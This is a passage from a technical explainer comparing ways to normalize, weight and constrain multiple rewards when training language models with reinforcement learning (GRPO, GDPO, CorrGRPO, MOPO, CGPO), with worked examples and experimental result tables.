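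Rare failures also count more. If 15 of 16 rollouts have the right format, each of those 15 gets a format advantage of 0.25, and the other one gets −3.75. A goal the model has almost mastered can therefore still decide the outcome in the few groups where a rollout misses it.

### Whether GDPO recovers a signal when totals tie

Liu and colleagues also argue that GDPO can find a useful signal when all the totals are equal. Their example has three rollouts, with a first reward of (1, 1, 0) and a second of (0, 0, 1). Every total is 1, so GRPO gives zeros. They state that GDPO gives non-zero advantages, but the arithmetic doesn't support this:

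- the first reward normalizes to (0.58, 0.58, −1.15)
- the second normalizes to (−0.58, −0.58, 1.15)
- the sum is (0, 0, 0)

Two equally weighted rewards cancel exactly after normalization whenever they add up to a constant. If r₂ = c − r₁, then r₂ deviates from its mean by the same amount as r₁ but in the opposite direction, and dividing by the standard deviation preserves this because both rewards have the same one.

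With three rewards the claim can hold. Here are four rollouts that each earn exactly one reward:

| | Rollout 1 | Rollout 2 | Rollout 3 | Rollout 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First reward | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Second reward | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Third reward | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| GRPO advantage | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| First reward, normalized | 0.87 | 0.87 | −0.87 | −0.87 |
| Second reward, normalized | −0.50 | −0.50 | 1.50 | −0.50 |
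| Third reward, normalized | −0.50 | −0.50 | −0.50 | 1.50 |
| GDPO sum | −0.13 | −0.13 | 0.13 | 0.13 |

GDPO favours rollouts 3 and 4 because each met a goal that no other rollout met. This could help keep rare but useful behaviour from disappearing. But the developer weighted the three goals equally, which makes the four rollouts equally good by those weights. GDPO's preference comes from how rare each success was in this group, so it may not match what the developer wants.

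Liu and colleagues support their argument by counting how many distinct sets of advantages each method can produce. GDPO produces many more than GRPO, and the gap widens as the number of rollouts or rewards increases. Random noise in the rewards would also raise the count, so it is weak evidence by itself, and training results are more informative.

### The tool-calling experiment

Liu and colleagues tested GDPO on tool calling, in which a model answers a request by choosing a function and filling in its arguments. They used two rewards. The format reward is 1 if the response has all the required parts in the right order, and 0 otherwise. The correctness reward compares the function names, argument names and argument values with a known answer, and ranges from −3 to 3. In a plain sum, correctness can therefore change the total by six times as much as format can.

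The experiments used Qwen2.5-Instruct models with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, trained on 4,000 examples for 100 steps with four rollouts per prompt and 512 prompts per batch. Scores on the Berkeley Function Call Leaderboard, a standard tool-calling benchmark, are averages over five runs.

| Model and method | Average accuracy (%) | Correct format (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5B before training | 17.9 | 4.7 |
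| 1.5B, GRPO | 30.2 | 76.3 |
| 1.5B, GRPO without dividing by the standard deviation | 29.3 | 0 |
| 1.5B, GDPO | 32.8 | 80.7 |
| 3B before training | 31.9 | 58.4 |
| 3B, GRPO | 39.2 | 81.6 |
| 3B, GDPO | 40.9 | 82.2 |

GDPO did better than GRPO on both goals at both model sizes, though its advantage was smaller for the larger model. Most of the improvement over the untrained models came from reinforcement learning itself. Liu and colleagues report further gains in experiments with length limits and code, where the main question is how to prioritize the goals.

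The 0% result is the most striking because removing the division solves the two-rollout problem. Totals of 0 and 2 then give larger advantages than totals of 0 and 1. The correctness reward rose about as high as with GDPO, but the model never learned the format, which Liu and colleagues attribute to unstable training.

The ranges of the rewards probably explain much of it. Suppose one group has four equally accurate calls, only one of which has the right format. Another group has two entirely correct calls and two entirely wrong ones, with formats tied. GRPO gives the well-formatted call an advantage of 1.5 and each correct call 0.87. Without dividing by the standard deviation, these become 0.75 and 3. The division had kept the format reward influential in groups where correctness didn't vary.

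In *Can Textual Reasoning Improve the Performance of MLLMs on Fine-grained Visual Classification?*, Zhu, Su and Liu (2026) tested nearly the same method under the name Multi-Reward Normalization (MRN). MRN normalizes each reward within the group and adds the results, without a batch step. They trained a small vision-language model to identify types of aircraft, flowers and cars from four examples per class, with one reward for format and one for the correct label. They wanted to keep the format reward, which rises early in training, from outweighing the label reward.

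Compared with GRPO, MRN raised accuracy by 1.1, 2.1 and 0.4 percentage points when all the parameters were trained, and by 0.7, 1.5 and 0.6 points when only a small set of added parameters was trained. These small but consistent gains suggest that a run with two rewards can work without the batch step.

### When nearly all rollouts tie

*SMOPD* (Wang, Bao and colleagues, 2026) reports very different results on almost the same tool-calling task. It uses GRPO and GDPO as baselines for a method that trains specialists and then combines them. With equal weights, only 8.8% of the 1.5B model's responses had the right format after GDPO training. On the 3B model, GRPO and GDPO both reached 97.5%.

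| 1.5B model | Liu and colleagues | Wang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct |
| Rewards | Correctness from −3 to 3, format 0 or 1 | The same |
| Rollouts per prompt | 4 | 8 |
| Training steps | 100 | 150 |
| Test | Function-calling benchmark | 80 held-out prompts from the training collection |
| Results reported | Average of five runs | One figure per method |
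| Correct format with GRPO | 76.3% | 5.0% |
| Correct format with GDPO | 80.7% | 8.8% |

Wang and colleagues attribute their result to how rarely the format reward varies. If no rollout in a group has the right format, every rollout gets a format reward of 0, and normalizing the zeros can't produce a signal. The correctness reward has many possible values, so it varies in most groups. In their example batch of eight prompts, correctness varies within every group but format varies within only one. Format therefore affects the update on only one prompt, even though the two rewards have equal weights. GDPO's batch step doesn't correct this because it divides everything by the same number.

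The starting models' format accuracy is consistent with this explanation. In the tests by Liu and colleagues, the untrained 1.5B model used the correct format 4.7% of the time and the untrained 3B model 58.4%. If the same rates held on the training prompts, 32% of the small model's groups of eight rollouts would contain both correct and incorrect formats, compared with 99% of the large model's groups.

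Changing the weights had the predicted effect. When Wang and colleagues weighted format at 0.9 and correctness at 0.1, the small model reached 97.5% on format, and its correctness reward stayed about the same (1.771, against 1.761 with equal weights). So the format reward provided a usable signal, but it was too weak with equal weights.

This doesn't explain why Liu and colleagues did so much better. They used four rollouts per prompt, so only 18% of groups would be mixed at a 4.7% success rate, and they trained for fewer steps. Both differences should have made the format harder to learn. The gap is as large for GRPO as for GDPO, so it probably has little to do with how either method normalizes the rewards.

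One possible reason is that each increase in the success rate of a rare behaviour produces more mixed groups, which strengthen the learning signal and raise the rate further. A run in which this starts early could end near 100%, while a similar run stays near zero. Liu and colleagues found that their GDPO runs varied considerably in how many steps they needed to learn the format. A single run is therefore weak evidence about the typical result, although it shows that GDPO can fail in this way.

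In a second experiment, Wang and colleagues used one reward model for helpfulness and another for harmlessness. Both models' scores vary in almost every group. The figures are averages of the two scores.

| Model | GRPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 5.607 | 5.598 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 5.425 | 5.498 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 5.461 | 5.583 |

GDPO was slightly worse on one model and better on the other two. Separate normalization seems to help when the rewards vary often, but these differences are modest.

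### When the differences are mostly noise

A reward that varies in every group can cause the opposite problem, since GRPO's division magnifies noise. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, describe a reward as the true quality of a response plus random noise:

rᵢ = fᵢ + εᵢ

Here ε is the noise, with variance τ², so the variance of the rewards within a group is about Var(f) + τ². GRPO divides by the square root of this variance, which gives every group the same spread. Most of that spread reflects quality when the responses clearly differ in quality. If they are about equally good, Var(f) is close to zero and most of the spread is noise, but the update is just as strong.

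In one test, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was trained on 10,000 chat prompts with a reward model. Without the division, the win rate rose from 48.7% to 52.6% on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of general chat responses, and from 61.1% to 68.1% on creative-writing prompts from another benchmark. Removing the division made little difference when maths answers received exact rewards of 0 or 1.

Li and colleagues normalized a single combined reward. Normalizing each reward separately can make the problem worse. In the coding example, suppose the developer replaces the length reward with a clarity score from a reward model, and the four programs are equally clear. Their scores differ by a hundredth of a point, only because of noise.

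| Program | Tests | Clarity score | GRPO advantage | GDPO sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: works | 1 | 2.01 | 0.88 | 2.09 |
| B: broken | 0 | 2.00 | −0.87 | −0.87 |
| C: works | 1 | 1.99 | 0.85 | −0.36 |
| D: broken | 0 | 2.00 | −0.87 | −0.87 |

When the rewards are simply added, the noise hardly matters because the test reward varies much more. GDPO enlarges the clarity differences until they outweigh the test reward, so training makes a working program less likely.

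Removing the division stopped the model from learning the format in the tool-calling experiment but improved the results in the chat experiment. The format check was exact but rarely varied, while the reward model's score varied all the time, often for no good reason. Whether to divide therefore depends on the reward, and a run with several rewards may need to treat them differently.

### Rewards that overlap

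Some rewards measure partly the same thing. A program that passes its tests must also run without errors, so a reward for running and a reward for passing tend to rise together. Hu, Jing and colleagues (2026), in *CorrGRPO*, examined how such correlations affect GRPO. The variance of a sum of rewards is the sum of all their variances and covariances:

Var(r₁ + … + rₙ) = Σₖ Σₘ Cov(rₖ, rₘ)

When rewards rise and fall together, their covariances are positive. This increases the standard deviation and makes the advantages smaller than the same deviations would produce without the overlap. Hu and colleagues see this as a useful adjustment for repeated information. However, covariance also depends on the scale of the rewards. In their example with three rewards, two have a correlation of 0.98, but the third has a much wider range and accounts for 91% of the total variance, so the overlap between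 the first two has almost no effect.

Their method, Correlation-Normalized GRPO (CorrGRPO), replaces each covariance with a correlation ρ, which always lies between −1 and 1:

Aᵢ = Σₖ (rₖ,ᵢ − mean(rₖ)) / ( √(Σₖ Σₘ ρₖₘ) + ε )

Here ε is again a tiny constant, and the rewards already include their weights. If a reward doesn't vary within the group, its correlations count as zero, including its correlation with itself.

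Suppose a developer accidentally includes the same reward twice. In CorrGRPO's formula, the numerator doubles, and so does the denominator, because all four correlations are 1 and the square root of their sum is 2. The advantage is therefore the same as with one copy, whereas the sum in GDPO's second step would double. The two methods thus treat agreement between rewards in opposite ways. For the two rollouts in the opening example, CorrGRPO gives totals of 0 and 1 the same advantages as totals of 0 and 2 (−0.5 and 0.5), which is what Liu and colleagues object to in GRPO. Their objection makes sense when the rewards measure separate goals, but if the rewards measure the same goal, CorrGRPO's correction is reasonable.

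Within a group, CorrGRPO only multiplies all the GRPO advantages by the same positive number, as Hu and colleagues show in an appendix. If there is also a third, unrelated reward, the duplicated reward therefore still counts twice as much as that one. Groups whose responses all have the same total reward still get no training signal. The method only changes how strongly one prompt counts compared with another.

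The scale of the rewards also matters again, because multiplying all of them by ten leaves their correlations unchanged and makes the advantages ten times larger. With only one reward, the formula reduces to GRPO without the division by the standard deviation.

Hu and colleagues tested the method on code with seven weighted rewards, including ones for valid syntax, speed, running without errors and passing all tests. They trained Qwen2.5-Coder models on 2,641 problems. The table gives the average percentage of problems solved on the first attempt across four benchmarks.

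| Model size | Before training | GRPO | GDPO | CorrGRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 23.84 | 25.96 | 25.95 | 28.05 |
| 1.5B | 32.48 | 35.59 | 35.40 | 36.39 |
| 3B | 41.93 | 43.29 | 43.41 | 45.56 |
| 7B | 47.64 | 47.28 | 48.88 | 51.49 |

CorrGRPO had the best average across benchmarks at every model size, while GDPO clearly beat GRPO only at 7B. But on recent competition problems, the 1.5B model solved 10.3% with CorrGRPO and 13.1% with GRPO.

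The method also did better than GRPO on tool calling with three models, but for two of them the gain was only 1.4 points, or about one example in the test set. For agents that had to complete tasks while resisting malicious instructions, the results ranged from a slight loss to a large gain. On the training benchmark, a score that combines usefulness and security rose from 60.1% to 89.6% for a 3B model and fell from 80.3% to 79.6% for an 8B model.

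It isn't clear that the correlations caused these improvements. In one run with only two rewards, about 94% of the programs ran without errors, and the share that passed the tests rose from 36% to 54%. If a single group had these success rates, the correlation between the two rewards would rise from about 0.19 to 0.27, which would increase the formula's denominator by only about 3%.

Dropping the standard deviation changes the advantages much more. It gives less influence to prompts whose rollouts hardly differ, which may reduce noise as Li and colleagues describe. The main experiments don't include GRPO without the division, so they can't separate this effect from the effect of the correlations. Adding the correction to GDPO gave no overall benefit: the 7B model averaged 48.2%, compared with 48.9% for GDPO alone. This isn't surprising, because GDPO already puts the rewards on similar scales,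 so the correction mostly multiplies the whole batch by one number.

### Choosing a normalization

The choice depends on how the rewards vary within groups. A developer needs to use the groups scored before training to measure, for each reward, the share of groups in which it varies, its usual standard deviation within a group, and its correlation with the other rewards.

Noise takes more work to measure. A judge model often gives the same response different scores, so the developer can measure its noise by having it grade a response several times. A reward model normally returns the same score every time, so the developer has to compare its rankings with those of people or a second reward model.

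| What the measurements show | What to do |
|---|---|
| Two rewards rank the rollouts almost identically | Merge them or lower their weights first, since none of these methods removes the double counting |
| A reward varies in very few groups | Get more rollouts to succeed, with easier prompts, partial credit or fine-tuning, or raise the reward's weight |
| The rewards are reliable and have similar standard deviations | Add them and use GRPO, because GDPO would give nearly the same ranking |
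| The rewards are reliable, vary often and have different scales | Use GDPO, with the weights applied after the first normalization |
| Much of a reward's variation is noise | Subtract the group mean and divide by a fixed number, such as the reward's usual standard deviation |

The fixed number in the last row follows from the arithmetic and would need a trial run. It puts the reward on a suitable scale without enlarging tiny differences much. If the clarity score usually has a standard deviation of 0.5 within a group, dividing by 0.5 turns a difference of 0.01 into 0.02, and program C keeps an advantage of about 0.85.

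A developer can mix these treatments, because GDPO scales each reward separately before adding them in its second step. For the coding assistant, the developer could use ordinary group normalization for the tests and the length limit, and a fixed divisor for clarity. If the success rates change a lot during training, the developer should repeat the measurements, since a reward that varied in most groups at the start may later vary in only a few.

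## Setting priorities among the objectives

Normalization puts rewards on comparable scales, but a developer must still decide which goals matter most. Fixed weights are easy to set, but changing them often has less effect than developers expect. Other options are to give one reward only to responses that also earn another, to set a minimum level for some goals, or to rank the goals strictly.

### Why fixed weights disappoint

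Liu and colleagues trained three reasoning models on 40,000 competition-level maths problems, using two rewards with equal weights. The correctness reward was 1 if the final answer matched the known solution. The length reward was 1 if the response had at most 4,000 tokens. Each run lasted 500 steps, with 16 rollouts per prompt.

The smallest model learned the length limit within about 100 steps with both GRPO and GDPO, while its correctness reward fell. Correctness then recovered and kept rising with GDPO, but with GRPO it recovered less and began to fall again after about 400 steps.

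The table shows results on AIME 2024, a hard maths competition. Each cell gives the accuracy, then the share of responses over the limit, both in per cent.

| Model | Before training | GRPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-1.5B | 29.8 / 91.5 | 23.1 / 10.8 | 29.4 / 6.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 55.4 / 85.6 | 50.2 / 2.1 | 53.1 / 0.2 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 63.7 / 71.3 | 54.6 / 2.5 | 56.9 / 0.1 |

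Training removed most of the overlong answers, but every model became less accurate on AIME. On the four other benchmarks, accuracy mostly stayed level or rose.

A developer who cares more about correctness than length can lower the weight of the length reward. Liu and colleagues tried this on the 7B model. With GDPO, cutting the weight from 1 to 0.5 raised accuracy from 53.1% to 53.8% and the share of over-long answers from 0.2% to 0.8%. Even at a weight of 0.25, only 3.9% of answers were too long, compared with 85.6% before training.

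Liu and colleagues say this happens because a model can shorten its answers much more easily than it can solve harder problems. The way GRPO computes advantages probably contributes too. Suppose the model writes four wrong answers to a problem, and two of them are within the length limit. With a length weight of 1, the totals are 1, 1, 0 and 0, and the short answers get an advantage of 0.87. With a weight of 0.25, the totals are 0.25, 0.25, 0 and 0, but the advantage is still 0.87, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels the weight.

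When the answers in a group are all wrong or all right, GRPO pushes towards shorter answers at full strength, whatever the weight on the length reward. GDPO applies the weight after normalizing, which weakens the push, but it still rewards only shortness in these groups.

### Conditioned rewards

A conditioned reward removes the push towards short wrong answers. If r_l is the more important reward and t is a threshold, the less important reward r_k becomes

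r_k′ = r_k if r_l ≥ t, and 0 otherwise

Liu and colleagues gave the length reward only to short responses that were also correct. If all four answers in a group are wrong, each then has a total reward of 0, and the group gives no training signal. In the earlier coding example, the short but broken program B loses its length reward, while the long but working program A keeps its reward for passing the tests. GRPO then gives A an advantage of 0.26 and B an advantage of −0.78, whereas the plain sum gave both 0.

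The next table shows the 7B model's AIME results with each version of the length reward. Before training, the model scored 55.4%, with 85.6% of its answers over the limit.

| Length weight | GRPO, plain | GDPO, plain | GRPO, conditioned | GDPO, conditioned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 50.2 / 2.1 | 53.1 / 0.2 | 53.3 / 29.2 | 57.7 / 12.3 |
| 0.75 | 51.2 / 2.5 | 54.4 / 1.5 | 55.5 / 38.3 | 56.0 / 31.9 |
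| 0.5 | 52.1 / 2.3 | 53.8 / 0.8 | 56.5 / 43.8 | 57.7 / 32.1 |
| 0.25 | 53.3 / 4.9 | 54.7 / 3.9 | 56.8 / 51.2 | 57.7 / 32.8 |

With equal weights and GDPO, conditioning the reward raised accuracy from 53.1% to 57.7%, above the untrained model's accuracy. The share of over-long answers rose from 0.2% to 12.3%, still far lower than before training. Conditioning also raised accuracy with GRPO, but GRPO did worse than GDPO on both measures.

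The size of the gain is uncertain because AIME 2024 has only 30 problems. The model answered each one 16 times, so a gain of 4.6 percentage points is about 22 more correct answers out of 480. GDPO's average accuracy over all five benchmarks rose from 68.8% to 70.4%.

Liu and colleagues also found that changing the weights had more predictable effects once the length reward was conditional. This is clear for GRPO, where each cut in the weight produced more long answers. But for GDPO on AIME, nearly all the change came between weights of 1.0 and 0.75, and accuracy followed no pattern.

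The claim that conditioning forces the model to maximize the more important reward first is only partly true. Within a group, a correct answer always ranks above a wrong one, but training maximizes an average over many prompts, and a policy can still raise that average by trading correctness for brevity. With equal weights on correctness and length, a policy that is correct 90% of the time but always too long averages 0.9, while one that is correct 60% of the time and always short averages 1.2. The more accurate policy scores higher only if the length weight is below 0.5, so a developer may need to both condition the length reward and lower its weight.

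Conditioning also fails when the model rarely earns the more important reward. If it almost never solves a certain kind of problem, it rarely gets the length reward there, so training does little to discourage very long attempts. When the important reward gives partial credit, a lower threshold can help, such as passing half the tests instead of all of them.

### Adding a third reward

Liu and colleagues then trained the 7B model on 24,000 coding problems. One reward was the share of tests passed, and the other was a length reward given only if the program passed every test. A second run added a third reward, which was 1 if the program ran without compilation or runtime errors. The table gives the GDPO results as percentages, in the order before training / two rewards / three rewards.

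| Test set | Tests passed | Programs with errors | Over-long responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apps | 28.1 / 68.3 / 67.8 | 32.9 / 23.5 / 18.8 | 73.9 / 5.0 / 8.5 |
| CodeContests | 47.3 / 65.8 / 65.6 | 29.7 / 13.2 / 2.5 | 83.0 / 14.3 / 15.8 |
| Codeforces | 46.5 / 71.2 / 69.4 | 27.8 / 5.6 / 1.8 | 82.8 / 18.4 / 13.6 |
| Taco | 28.1 / 48.4 / 45.1 | 48.9 / 36.2 / 28.0 | 78.0 / 10.8 / 10.6 |

The third reward reduced errors on all four test sets, by 3.8 to 10.7 points. It also lowered GDPO's pass rate on all four, by 0.5 points on Apps, 0.2 on CodeContests, 1.8 on Codeforces and 3.3 on Taco. GRPO's pass rate rose by 0.9 to 2.4 points on the first three sets and fell by 0.7 on Taco. With three rewards, the two methods had almost the same pass rate, but GDPO had fewer errors and fewer over-long responses.

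The new reward did not require correct output, so a program that ran but printed the wrong result received it in full. Limiting the reward to programs that pass every test would not help, because those programs already run without errors and the new reward would duplicate the test reward. If the lost accuracy matters, lowering the weight of the new reward is the simpler option.

### Whether weighted sums miss good trade-offs

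Lu, Wang and colleagues (2025) state in *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting* that fixed weights provably fail to reach the non-convex parts of a Pareto front, where the front curves inwards.

Three policies might have average scores of (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.4, 0.4) on two objectives. If the first objective has weight w and the second has 1 − w, the policies' weighted sums are w, 1 − w and 0.4. Either w or 1 − w is at least 0.5, so the balanced policy never has the highest sum, even though each of the others scores lower than it on one objective.

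However, a developer could flip a fair coin for each prompt to decide which of the first two policies to use. This mixture averages (0.5, 0.5), which is better than the balanced policy's (0.4, 0.4) on both objectives, so the developer loses nothing by never choosing the balanced policy.

The same reasoning works in general, because an average reward is linear in the probabilities of the responses:

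J_k(π) = Σₓ p(x) Σ_y π(y | x) r_k(x, y)

Here p(x) is the probability of prompt x, and r_k is the reward for objective k.

1. Take any two policies, π₁ and π₂, and a number α between 0 and 1.
2. Give each response the probability απ₁(y | x) + (1 − α)π₂(y | x). These probabilities sum to 1, so they define a valid policy.
3. On every objective, the new policy's average reward is αJ_k(π₁) + (1 − α)J_k(π₂).
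4. Every point on the straight line between two achievable outcomes is therefore achievable too, which is what makes a set convex.

Because the set is convex, at each point on the front a straight line (or a plane, with three objectives) can touch the set without cutting through it. The slope of that line or plane gives weights for which the point is optimal. Generating text token by token doesn't change this, since token probabilities can express any distribution over whole responses.

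Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) proved a version of this in *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* for tasks with finitely many states and actions. When policies may be random, a policy is Pareto-optimal exactly when it maximizes some weighted sum with positive weights. This can fail if only deterministic policies are allowed, because some Pareto-optimal policies may not maximize any such sum, as in the example with three policies.

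A toy problem in *Multi-Objective Preference Optimization* (Agnihotri, Jain and colleagues, 2025) shows why this distinction matters. The paper reports that training on a weighted sum misses large parts of the front. In one of its two examples, the input x and the output y lie between 0 and 1, and the rewards are (x + y)² and log((1 + x)/(1 + y)). For an input of 0, the output 0.5 scores 0.25 on the first reward and −0.41 on the second. Choosing between the outputs 0 and 1 by coin flip gives average scores of 0.50 and −0.35, which are better on both rewards. In this example, the outputs that a weighted sum can't reach are all worse than some random mixture.

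Even if weights can reach every point, they may not let a developer choose one. With equal weights, every mixture of (1, 0) and (0, 1) has the same weighted sum, 0.5. With any other weights, one of the two extremes wins. Qiu and colleagues recommend Tchebycheff scalarization, which minimizes the largest weighted shortfall:

maxₖ λₖ (Vₖ* + ι − Vₖ)

Vₖ is the policy's score on objective k, Vₖ* is the best score any policy can achieve on it, λₖ is its weight, and ι is a tiny constant. In the example, equal weights select (0.5, 0.5), and weights of 2/3 and 1/3 select about (0.67, 0.33). A KL penalty also helps with ordinary weighted sums because it leaves only one best policy for each choice of weights.

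### Where the convexity argument breaks down

The argument assumes that training can produce any policy, but a network can represent only some of them. *Revisiting Scalarization in Multi-Task Learning* (Hu, Xian and colleagues, 2023) studies this limit in small linear networks that learn several prediction tasks with a shared layer. When the shared layer is at least as wide as the number of tasks, the network can do its best on all of them at once, and training with any positive task weights finds that solution. When the layer is narrower, the tasks must share limited capacity. In an example with three tasks and a shared layer of width one, the achievable outcomes form four curved surfaces, and no choice of task weights finds a balanced solution that lies in a valley where the surfaces meet. As a remedy, Hu and colleagues suggest choosing at random between several trained models.

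It is unclear how much this matters for a large language model, which has far more capacity than these networks. Lu and colleagues point out that the relationship between a model's parameters and its rewards is highly non-convex. This can make the best policy hard to find, but it doesn't mean the set of achievable outcomes is also non-convex. The poor results with fixed weights in the maths experiment were probably due more to easy rewards and tied groups than to the shape of the front.

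A nonlinear preference also changes the problem, because a random mixture of policies can score higher than any policy in it. Suppose a developer judges a model by the lower of its two average scores. Policies with average scores of (1, 0) and (0, 1) both get 0, but choosing between them with equal probability gets 0.5. *Learning Fair Pareto-Optimal Policies in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that for fairness preferences like this one, random policies can reach outcomes that deterministic ones can't. According to *Computing the Exact Pareto Front in Average-Cost Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes* (2026), with K objectives the best policy is a mixture of at most K deterministic Pareto-optimal policies, as long as the preference always favours an improvement on any one objective.

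Users, however, see individual responses rather than averages. If every response has the scores given above, the coin flip always produces a response that fails completely on one objective. The balanced policy scores 0.4 on both every time, and many users would prefer it. No weights on the two separate rewards will select the balanced policy, but a single reward equal to the lower of the two scores on each response will. A conditioned reward works similarly because it scores a combination of qualities within one response.

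### Setting floors

Developers often find it easier to state a required level than a weight. For the coding assistant, they might want the most helpful model whose programs pass the tests at least 90% of the time. This is a constrained problem: maximize R₁ while keeping R₂ at or above a floor b. The standard approach uses a Lagrangian:

L = R₁ + λ(R₂ − b), with λ ≥ 0

Training alternates between two updates. The policy changes to increase L, while the multiplier λ changes according to

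λ ← max(0, λ + η(b − R₂))

where η is a step size. If R₂ is below the floor, λ rises and the constrained goal counts for more. If R₂ is above it, λ falls, eventually to zero. For any given λ, the policy is maximizing a weighted sum with weights of 1 and λ, so a floor is a way of letting training find the weight.

Adjusting λ during training can be unstable. In the earlier example with mixtures of (1, 0) and (0, 1), a floor of 0.3 on the second objective makes (0.7, 0.3) the best mixture. But the policy moves to (1, 0) when λ is slightly below 1 and to (0, 1) when it is slightly above, so training can swing between them. Agnihotri (2025), in the thesis *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization*, notes that Lagrangian methods often oscillate or satisfy their constraints only weakly. If no policy can reach the floor, λ keeps growing until the main objective has little influence on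 training.

Multi-Objective Preference Optimization (MOPO), the method of Agnihotri and colleagues, applies floors to existing preference data, without a reward model or new rollouts. Let p(y) be the probability that annotators prefer response y to an alternative on the main objective, and let q(y) be the same for a constrained objective. Without constraints, MOPO would maximize the average of p minus a KL penalty of strength τ. With a floor on q, the best policy changes the probability of each response by the ratio

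π(y) / π_ref(y) = exp( (p(y) + λq(y)) / τ − 1 )

MOPO then fine-tunes the policy to imitate the existing responses, weighting each one by this ratio. It also uses a cautious estimate of the constrained objective, because a floor that is barely met on the training data may not be met on new prompts.

In practice, developers don't know which floors are achievable. MOPO therefore resets each floor at regular intervals to a fraction of the level a recent policy reached. This avoids impossible targets, but it is weaker than a fixed requirement. If the fraction is 0.9 and the policy drops to the floor each time, it loses 27% of its original level after three resets.

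Agnihotri and colleagues compared the methods on a 7B chat model with three objectives. The scores come from reward models and are normalized.

| Method | Helpfulness | Humour | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF on helpfulness alone | 0.76 | −0.42 | −0.23 |
| MODPO, a weighted-sum method | 0.04 | −0.09 | 0.08 |
| PARM, which takes the desired weights as an input | 0.31 | 0.17 | 0.23 |
| MOPO | 0.39 | 0.22 | 0.17 |

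MOPO scored higher than MODPO on every objective but lower than PARM on harmlessness. MODPO's low scores probably come from its training method rather than a limit of weighted sums, since a weighted sum with all the weight on helpfulness is the same as the objective in the first row. In tests with two objectives, many of the differences between MOPO and PARM were about as large as the variation between runs.

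Floors apply to the average across responses. In another test, Agnihotri and colleagues constrained response length to a range. The mean length stayed within it in every case, but individual responses could still be too short or too long.

### Requiring every response to follow the rules

Some requirements apply to every response, such as giving the correct answer to a maths problem. Xu, Helenowski and colleagues (2024), in *The Perfect Blend*, developed Constrained Generative Policy Optimization (CGPO) at Meta for this purpose. A set of judges checks each response. Some are programs that run unit tests or compare answers, while others are language models that look for factual errors, unsafe content or needless refusals. The reward is

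R(x, y) = σ( r(x, y) − r(x, ȳ) ) if y passes every judge, and 0 otherwise

Here r is the reward model, ȳ is a baseline response to the same prompt, and the logistic function σ keeps the reward between 0 and 1. The policy-gradient version of CGPO subtracts the batch's average reward, so training lowers the probability of responses that fail a judge. It needs no multipliers. In effect, CGPO uses a conditioned reward, in which preference counts only after a response passes all the checks.

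Xu and colleagues trained a 70B Llama 3 model on chat, instruction following, reasoning, engagement and safety. They compared CGPO with PPO, which used one reward model for all the tasks and no judges. The table shows the policy-gradient version of CGPO. The last two rows are error rates, so lower is better.

| Test | Before reinforcement learning | PPO | CGPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 0.44 | 0.46 | 0.48 |
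| HumanEval, no examples in the prompt | 0.15 | 0.006 | 0.76 |
| HumanEval, four examples | 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.71 |
| MBPP, no examples | 0.51 | 0.002 | 0.63 |
| MBPP, four examples | 0.57 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| Safety violations | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| Needless refusals | 0.16 | 0.12 | 0.04 |

PPO's coding scores collapsed when the prompt had no examples. With four examples, PPO did almost as well as CGPO, so the model had probably learned to present its answers in a way that failed the tests, rather than forgotten how to program. When Xu and colleagues removed the judges from CGPO, its coding scores without examples also fell sharply after about 180 training steps.

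This shows that the judges were useful, but not that a strict condition works better than a weighted sum. PPO's reward did not include the unit test results, and adding them might have prevented the collapse. The rules were also not absolute in practice, since this version of CGPO produced more safety violations than PPO, although it refused far fewer harmless requests.

### Ranking the goals strictly

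Under a strict ranking, also called lexicographic optimization, no gain on a less important goal can make up for any loss on a more important one. The developer first finds the highest achievable level of the most important goal, then maximizes the second goal among the policies that reach that level, and so on. A strict ranking is therefore the same as setting a floor on each more important goal at the highest level possible.

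A strict ranking of objectives is usually too demanding when the scores are averages. Suppose one version of the assistant scores 0.80 for helpfulness and 0.30 for concision, and another scores 0.79 for both. If helpfulness comes first, the strict ranking selects the first version, although the 0.01 difference in helpfulness could easily be noise. Allowing a loss of up to 0.02 in helpfulness selects the second version, but the ranking then becomes an ordinary floor of 0.78 on helpfulness.

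Strict ranking of objectives makes more sense for comparing single responses, where exact rewards often tie. With three rewards of 0 or 1, weights of 4, 2 and 1 rank responses strictly, because the two lower weights add up to less than the top one. Training on the weighted sum can still lower the top objective's success rate. A fall of 10 percentage points in that rate lowers the average weighted reward by 0.4, and a rise of 20 points in the second objective's success rate raises it by the same amount.

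### Choosing a method

Developers can combine these methods, for example by setting a minimum for test results, making the length reward conditional, and weighting the remaining goals.

| Method | When to use it | Example for the coding assistant | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | The goals are similarly difficult, and a gain on one can make up for a loss on another | Balance clarity against detail | The model learns the easiest reward first, and small changes in the weights do little |
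| Conditions | A quality has no value unless the same response has another one | Reward short programs only if they pass the tests | The model gets no signal for the second goal where it rarely achieves the first |
| Floors | The developer can state the average level that a goal must reach | Maximize helpfulness while at least 90% of programs pass | Training can oscillate, the floor may be impossible, and single responses can still fail |
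| Strict ranking | Nothing can make up for a loss on the top goal, and responses often tie on it | Of two programs that pass every test, prefer the shorter | With noisy or finely graded scores, the lower goals almost never count |

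## Changing the weights during training

A model improves on different goals at different speeds, but fixed weights stay the same for the whole run. When Lu and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on maths problems with one reward at a time, response length stopped improving after about 165 steps, while clarity reached its best level only after step 240. Dynamic weighting changes the weights during training, usually to move effort from goals the model has nearly mastered to goals it is still learning. Dynamic weighting methods differ in what they measure, and some ignore the developer's own weights.

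### How a mastered reward gets in the way

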